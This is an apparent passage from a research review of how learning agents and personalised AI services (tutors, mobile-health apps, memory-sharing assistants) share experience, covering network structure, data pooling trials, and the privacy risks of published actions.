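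Simulations of this kind often use an NK landscape, in which a solution consists of N yes-or-no choices and the effect of each choice depends on K others. A tutor designing a whole course might face such a problem, because videos help only if there is also homework, and homework helps only if the pupil gets feedback. When K is zero, an agent can reach the best solution by improving one choice at a time. When K is large, it soon gets stuck at a solution that changing any one choice would make worse, even though changing several together would improve it.

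Bandit problems can show the same effect. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviews work by philosophers who simulated groups of scientists choosing between two arms and seeing each other's results. Larger groups with fewer links were more likely to settle on the better arm. In a fully connected group, everyone sees a run of bad luck on the better arm and may give up on it at once, whereas in a sparsely connected group some members haven't seen those results yet and keep testing it.

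Evidence from people is mixed. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* found that groups with slow communication networks outperformed those with fast ones in every trial of a data science competition. An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts found the opposite.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offered an explanation. They simulated 100 agents on landscapes with 15 choices. Each agent looked at a few others, adopted a solution from them if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one choice. Slow networks did better when agents considered the best solution they saw, and fast networks did better when agents considered the most common one. Copying the best solution spreads it so quickly that a slower network helps, while copying the majority already spreads solutions slowly.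 Mason and Watts's participants were much more likely to copy a solution if several others had it, which fits this explanation.

Smaldino and colleagues argue that all these results follow from one principle. Anything that keeps a group considering different solutions for longer delays agreement but improves the solution the group finally agrees on. The main exceptions are problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members' interests conflict. The models also assume that everyone agrees on how good a solution is, but tutors with different pupils may disagree.

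When agents choose among ten kinds of lesson over 200 evenings, slowing communication probably does more harm than good. The agents have few ways to get stuck on a poor choice and little time to learn, and a rule such as UCB keeps them exploring in any network.

### The same question with deep reinforcement learning

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on agents with neural networks. Ten agents each played their own copy of a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. They sent random samples from their replay buffers to their neighbours, so they shared outcomes as well as actions. A group succeeded if at least one member found the best sequence.

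In the game that was hardest to solve greedily, two paths each led to a decent reward, but an agent could get the best reward only by going partway along both and combining the results.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs whose members sometimes visited other pairs | 65% |
| Small-world network | 30% |
| Ring | 20% |
| Fully connected | 0% |

Sharing with everyone made each agent's memory more varied but also made the agents' memories more alike, so the group as a whole had seen less. Larger fully connected groups did even worse, while larger groups with fewer links did better.

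This is stronger evidence against full connection than for sharing. In this game, the pairs' lead over ten agents that shared nothing wasn't statistically significant. In another game, where only one of ten paths led to the highest reward, that lead was significant and the pairs beat every alternative. In the third game, which had a single path, sharing brought no clear benefit, and the fully connected group was the slowest of the sharing groups. Its agents kept changing their behaviour as new experiences came in.

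Every form of sharing did worse when agents more often sent the experiences that ranked as most useful in their own training. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that recipients should rank these experiences again, because something that surprised the sender may not surprise the recipient.

### Copying rules found by reinforcement learning

In all these simulations, researchers chose the copying rule. Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, used training to find one. They used 100 agents on a landscape with 15 interdependent choices, much like Barkoczi and Galesic's. In each of 200 rounds, an agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three random others, and how common each solution was and how it ranked. A neural network produced the agent's next solution. All 100 agents used the same network, and each received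 its own payoff as its reward.

The rule went through four stages:

1. At first, the agents ignored each other and chose at random.
2. After about 1,500 rounds of training, they copied the most common solution.
3. After about 2,500, they copied the best solution.
4. After more than 3,000, they copied the best solution only if it was better than their own. Otherwise they tried something random.

The final rule earned an average payoff of 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 hand-written rules. Both rules either copied the best solution or searched at random. This differs from Barkoczi and Galesic's result, where copying the majority won on complex landscapes. Their agents explored by changing one choice at a time, so once everyone had copied the same solution, the group got stuck if no single change improved it. Random search can still find a better solution, so the group can copy the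 best one without getting stuck. The variety that Smaldino and colleagues consider essential came from exploration rather than from the network or from slow copying.

Training also adjusted how exactly the agents copied. When the landscape changed every 50 rounds, they reproduced each choice in the best solution with 99.4% probability. On a smoother landscape with twice as many rounds, that probability fell to 92.7%, which allowed more useful errors. Each version did best in the environment where it had trained and clearly worse in the other one.

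In the last stage, an agent that is doing better than those it sees abandons its solution and searches at random, which rarely benefits that agent in the next round. Ha and Jeong interpret this as long-term cooperation, because somebody has to supply new solutions for others to copy. But since all the agents ran the same network, none of them could go on copying while the rest explored. The experiment identifies a good rule for a group in which everyone follows it, but it doesn't show that separately trained agents would settle on it, and Rogers' copiers are a reason to doubt that they would. The agents could also see each other's payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show what rule training would produce for tutors that see only each other's choices.

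## What sharing between personalised AI services has achieved

Some health apps already work much like the imagined tutors. Each adapts to one person, acts a few times a day at most, and gets a noisy result back. These apps learn slowly, partly because data are scarce. They also can't explore freely because, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, badly chosen messages burden people, who may then delete the app. Using other users' results could reduce the exploration each app needs.

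A developer can give each user a separate learner, train one learner on all users' data, or combine the two approaches, which is called partial pooling. If a different company serves the other users, their results may be unavailable, and a service may observe only which actions the other services chose.

### Starting from the average

A learner that uses only one user's data eventually suits that user but begins with no information. A learner that pools all users' data starts well, but it treats a pupil who does badly with quizzes like everyone else all year. With partial pooling, the estimate for a new user starts at the group average and moves towards that user's results.

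Suppose quizzes work 70% of the time for the average pupil, and individual pupils typically differ from this by about 14 percentage points. With that much variation, the group average should count for as much as ten evenings of the pupil's own results. (This assumes that pupils' success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities.) After n quizzes and s correct answers, the estimate is

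(7 + s) / (10 + n).

The table follows a pupil for whom quizzes work only 40% of the time.

| Quizzes given | Correct answers | Separate learner | Partial pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 40 | 16 | 40% | 46% | 70% |

The separate learner looks best here only because the pupil's results exactly match their true success rate. Almost a third of pupils with that true rate would answer at least three of the first five quizzes correctly, and a separate learner would then estimate their success rate at 60% or more.

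The right amount of pooling depends on how much users differ. If pupils typically differed by only 7 points, the group average should count for as much as about 42 evenings of one pupil's own data. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) is a bandit learner that estimates this variation as it runs. It models each user's responses as a population average plus a personal deviation, and pools more when it estimates that the deviations are small.

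Simulated trials of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to take short walks, compared full pooling of users' data, partial pooling, and a separate learner for each user. In one version, walking suggestions were the better message in 75% of situations for one group of users and in 25% for the other. Full pooling sent suggestions 49% of the time to the first group and 46% to the second, so it treated the groups almost the same. Separate learners sent them 65% and 49% of the time, and partial pooling 59% and 36%. Full pooling did very well when all users responded alike.

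Partial pooling of this kind is limited for unusual users because it draws each person towards the average of everyone, even if a few other users would be much better guides. Tomkins and colleagues considered pooling by similarity, but write that nobody yet knows what a good measure of similarity would be in mobile health.

### Three trials in mobile health

| Trial | Participants | Decisions per person | Learner |
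|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps pilot | 10 | About 100 | Partly pooled |
| Oralytics | 79 | 140 | Fully pooled |
| MiWaves | 120 planned | 60 | Partly pooled |

None of the three assigned some participants to a pooled learner and others to separate learners, so the evidence on what pooling contributed comes from simulations and retrospective analyses.

In the HeartSteps pilot, ten people with stage 1 hypertension used the app as part of a 90-day trial. The learner also had data from ten participants who had joined earlier. The app could make up to five decisions a day, but people were often already active or out of reach, so only about 23% of these decisions were usable.

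Participants walked more in the half hour after a suggestion than when the app sent nothing. The average logarithm of their step count was 4.47 with a suggestion and 3.65 without, or roughly 87 and 38 steps if these are natural logarithms. But the algorithm used information such as location and recent engagement with the app to decide when to send suggestions, so some of the difference may come from the timing.

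Tomkins and colleagues then fitted all three kinds of learner to the pilot data. The separate learners' estimates barely changed from their starting values, while both pooled versions learned faster. In the partially pooled learner's estimates, suggestions appeared to help one user in a particular situation but showed little sign of helping another. A fully pooled learner might have sent the second user too many suggestions.

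Oralytics, an app that tries to get dental patients to brush better, provides a direct comparison between full pooling and none, though only in simulation. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app. An electric toothbrush records each patient's brushing, and twice a day the app uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send an encouraging prompt. Each participant used it for 70 days. They all shared one model, which the system updated every Sunday with everyone's results.

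After the trial, Trella and colleagues simulated it 500 times, using a model fitted to each of the 72 participants with usable data. The average brushing score was 69.72 seconds with full pooling and 69.38 with separate learners. They conclude that pooling was worth it. The difference is too large to be simulation noise, but it is only a third of a second, or 0.5%. Pooling made no clear difference for people who brushed less. The 25th-percentile score was 43.05 seconds with pooling and 43.02 without.

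During the real trial, the pooled learner learned to favour evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. To rule out chance, Trella and colleagues compared this trend with simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in that situation, and the real trend was clearly stronger. In another situation where the learner seemed to have learned that prompts worked, the same check suggested that this was only luck.

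MiWaves was an app meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) ruled out a separate learner for each user because two messaging decisions a day for 30 days would provide too little data. They compared partial pooling, full pooling and random messaging in 15 simulated settings, based on 42 users from an earlier study. At each decision, a user earned between 0 and 3 points for engaging with the app, so the maximum over the 30 days was 180. The table shows three of the settings.

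| Simulated setting | Partial pooling | Full pooling | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages have minimal effect, users don't tire of them | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Messages have minimal effect, all users can tire of them badly | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |
| Messages have a large effect, users don't tire of them | 132.3 | 132.2 | 131.1 |

Partial pooling's largest lead over full pooling was under one point, in the first row, where full pooling did no better than sending messages at random. When users tired of messages, learning added more than nine points, but it made no difference whether the pooling was partial or full. The simulations may understate the benefit of partial pooling, because Ghosh and colleagues added stronger effects in a way that also made the users more alike.

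The real trial ran from March to May 2024, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The study used a partly pooled learner throughout, so even a good health outcome would not show how much the pooling helped.

These gains are far smaller than those estimated for the ten-arm tutors, where pooling cut each tutor's loss from 33 correct answers a year to less than one. That estimate assumed identical pupils and large differences between ten options. The apps choose between sending a message and sending nothing, and the choice often makes little difference. MiWaves also kept the probability of a message between 20% and 80% to make the data easier to analyse. Even a learner that had identified the better action had to take the other one at least a fifth of the time, so no method could do much better than another.

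### What pooling adds to the work

Pooling makes a trial harder to analyse because researchers can no longer treat two participants as independent if one's results change which messages the other receives. Partly for this reason, MiWaves used a smoothed version of Thompson sampling, so that its message probabilities would be more stable if someone repeated the study.

A shared system can also fail for many people at once. One fault in Oralytics affected 23 participants and another affected 24, but they still received prompts because their phones had stored schedules to fall back on. In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, and one person received a decision meant for another. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this error, which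 the developers fixed within a day. Separate learners on the same server could suffer similar faults, so these are partly problems of running any central service.

Developers can avoid some of this by sharing only between trials. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a forthcoming physical-activity trial in which each participant will have a separate learner, with starting estimates taken from a HeartSteps trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients. This lets new participants benefit from the earlier trial's data without affecting one another. However, the old data may no longer fit, because people and digital health technology can change considerably within a few years, as Gazi and colleagues note.

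### Assistants that share memories

Assistants based on language models can share experience as text, without further training. An assistant that has worked out how to book a flight on an awkward website can write down the steps for others. But its notes may also include its user's preference for aisle seats.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a memory system designed to separate general procedures from users' preferences. After a task, a language model rewrites the experience as a general procedure and removes the user's particular choices. A coding procedure might include a step to check the user's naming convention, but not the convention itself. The procedure goes into the assistant's own memory and, after a second round of editing, into a shared pool. For a new task, the assistant retrieves up to five procedures in total from both,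 but it looks up preferences only in its own user's records.

Hu and colleagues tested this with four models on three benchmarks. On a web-navigation test, assistants with shared procedures got 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more of the steps right than assistants with only their own user's memory. On a test of personal services such as deliveries and travel, their average success rate was 1.3 to 2.5 points higher. The web test favoured sharing because Hu and colleagues removed experience with the same website from each user's own memory. Sharing helped most when an assistant had little relevant experience of its own.

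In another version, assistants could also retrieve other users' preferences. The system labelled these as hints from someone else and reserved space for the user's own preferences. The table shows scores out of 100 on the coding benchmark.

| Model | Own memory only | Shared procedures | Shared procedures and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 78.4 | 78.5 | 77.2 |
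| Gemma 4-26B | 56.2 | 57.6 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 69.0 | 63.0 |

Three of the four models did worse when they could see other people's preferences than when they shared nothing. This is the clearest case in these tests of irrelevant habits spreading, and the labels didn't prevent it. Gemma lost more than six points from full sharing, while the most any model gained from sharing procedures was 2.9 points.

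Information about an agent's own user improved performance far more than information learned from other users. Qwen's coding score rose from 2.6 with no memory to 59.8 with only its user's preferences. When Hu and colleagues gave it the complete list of those preferences and no shared procedures, it scored 3.2 points higher than with ShareMem.

These were benchmarks, so the results did not affect real users. The service test stored only fully successful tasks, which keeps many errors out of the shared memory but leaves no warnings about what failed. A shared memory can contain only what somebody has tried, so if users explore as briefly as those in the 2026 model by Banihashem and colleagues, it may never include the best approach.

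Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025), in *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, let coding agents choose whether to write in a searchable journal, post on a Twitter-like feed, or ignore both. The agents ran on two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Each team worked through 34 programming problems, starting with an empty journal and feed. A second group then attempted the same problems with access to everything the first had written.

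On the six problems that were hardest for Sonnet 3.7, an agent without these tools cost $0.72 per problem on average. The average cost fell by 39% with a feed that started empty, but by only 21% when the earlier posts were available, which suggests that shared knowledge was not the main benefit. The median cost was lower with the earlier posts ($0.31 against $0.44), so they usually helped. The average was higher because a few runs became very expensive, with the worst 1% costing over $2.20.

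Agents wrote two to nine times as often as they read. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting a problem into words accounts for much of the benefit, as it does for programmers who explain a bug to a rubber duck. The first group did have some shared knowledge, though, because its agents could read posts about earlier problems in the set.

The reported savings on hard problems are probably overestimates. Reed and colleagues chose the problems on which agents without the tools had been expensive, and some of those runs must have been expensive by bad luck. A second attempt would have cost less on average even without a journal or feed. Across all 34 problems, the most reliable gain was an 8% to 9% saving with a journal that already had entries. Almost all agents solved the problems with or without the tools, so little could improve except cost.

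### Watching without seeing results

The health apps send actions and results to a common server, and the assistants exchange written accounts of their experience, so none of these services relies on actions alone.

The examples that motivate action-only methods are hypothetical. Mirzaei and colleagues tested their free-energy method only on simulated bandits, not on real tutors or recommenders. Karimian and colleagues, who also tested their method on simulated bandits, imagine an international web store with a separate pricing agent for each country. Each agent sees the prices that the others set, but privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR prevent it from seeing whether customers bought anything.

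The store example supports learning from actions alone less strongly than it appears to. A single company could let its agents exchange totals, such as the share of visitors who bought at each price, which would be more informative than the prices alone. Competing companies have more reason to hide their results, but their prices are still public. Tutoring companies would have to agree to publish what their tutors do, because lessons are not public.

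### What an action reveals about its user

Publishing a personalised service's actions reveals information about its user, because the service chooses those actions to suit the user. The better they suit the user, the more they reveal.

An attacker could also use the methods developed by Guo, Agrawal and colleagues and by Petriconi and colleagues for inferring a learner's estimates from its actions. If the learner is an AI tutor, those estimates describe how well a pupil does with reading, quizzes or videos. An observer can therefore work out roughly what the pupil's test results were without seeing them.

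Actions can also depend directly on sensitive facts. In MiWaves, the algorithm based each decision on three inputs, including whether the participant had recently reported using cannabis. Suppose it sent a message with probability 60% after reported use and 40% otherwise, and an observer knew this. One message would reveal little. But if someone received 36 messages in 60 decisions, the odds would be about 130 to 1 that they had been using cannabis throughout rather than not at all, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand.

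The limits on MiWaves' probabilities happen to offer some protection. The probability of sending a message was always between 20% and 80%, so no single decision could change such odds by more than a factor of four. Over 60 decisions, however, even much smaller factors multiply to near certainty.

Services can hide individual choices and still share useful totals. In randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, each tutor flips a coin. On heads it reports its pupil's best lesson, and on tails it reports one of the ten lessons at random. If a tutor reports quizzes, an observer who had put the chance that quizzes were best for that pupil at 10% can raise it only to 55%.

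It is still possible to estimate the group's preferences from the reports. If quizzes are best for 30% of 400 pupils, about 20% of the reports will name quizzes. Subtracting the 5% expected from random answers and doubling the result gives 30% again, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. With only ten pupils, the typical error would be about 21 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

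Services can also replace a user's details with codes that many users share. A tutor might send only "weak reader, first term" with the lesson and its result, instead of the pupil's full history. The server might then discard any code that too few pupils have. This lets services pool outcomes with less risk to any one person, but it also removes the rarest cases, so pupils with unusual needs gain the least.

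Both methods protect a single report better than a long series. If a tutor flips the coin again every evening, its pupil's best lesson will soon stand out, because it appears in 55% of the reports and each other lesson appears in only 5%. To prevent this, the tutor would have to report rarely or keep repeating its first answer, and other tutors would then learn little about how the pupil's needs change.
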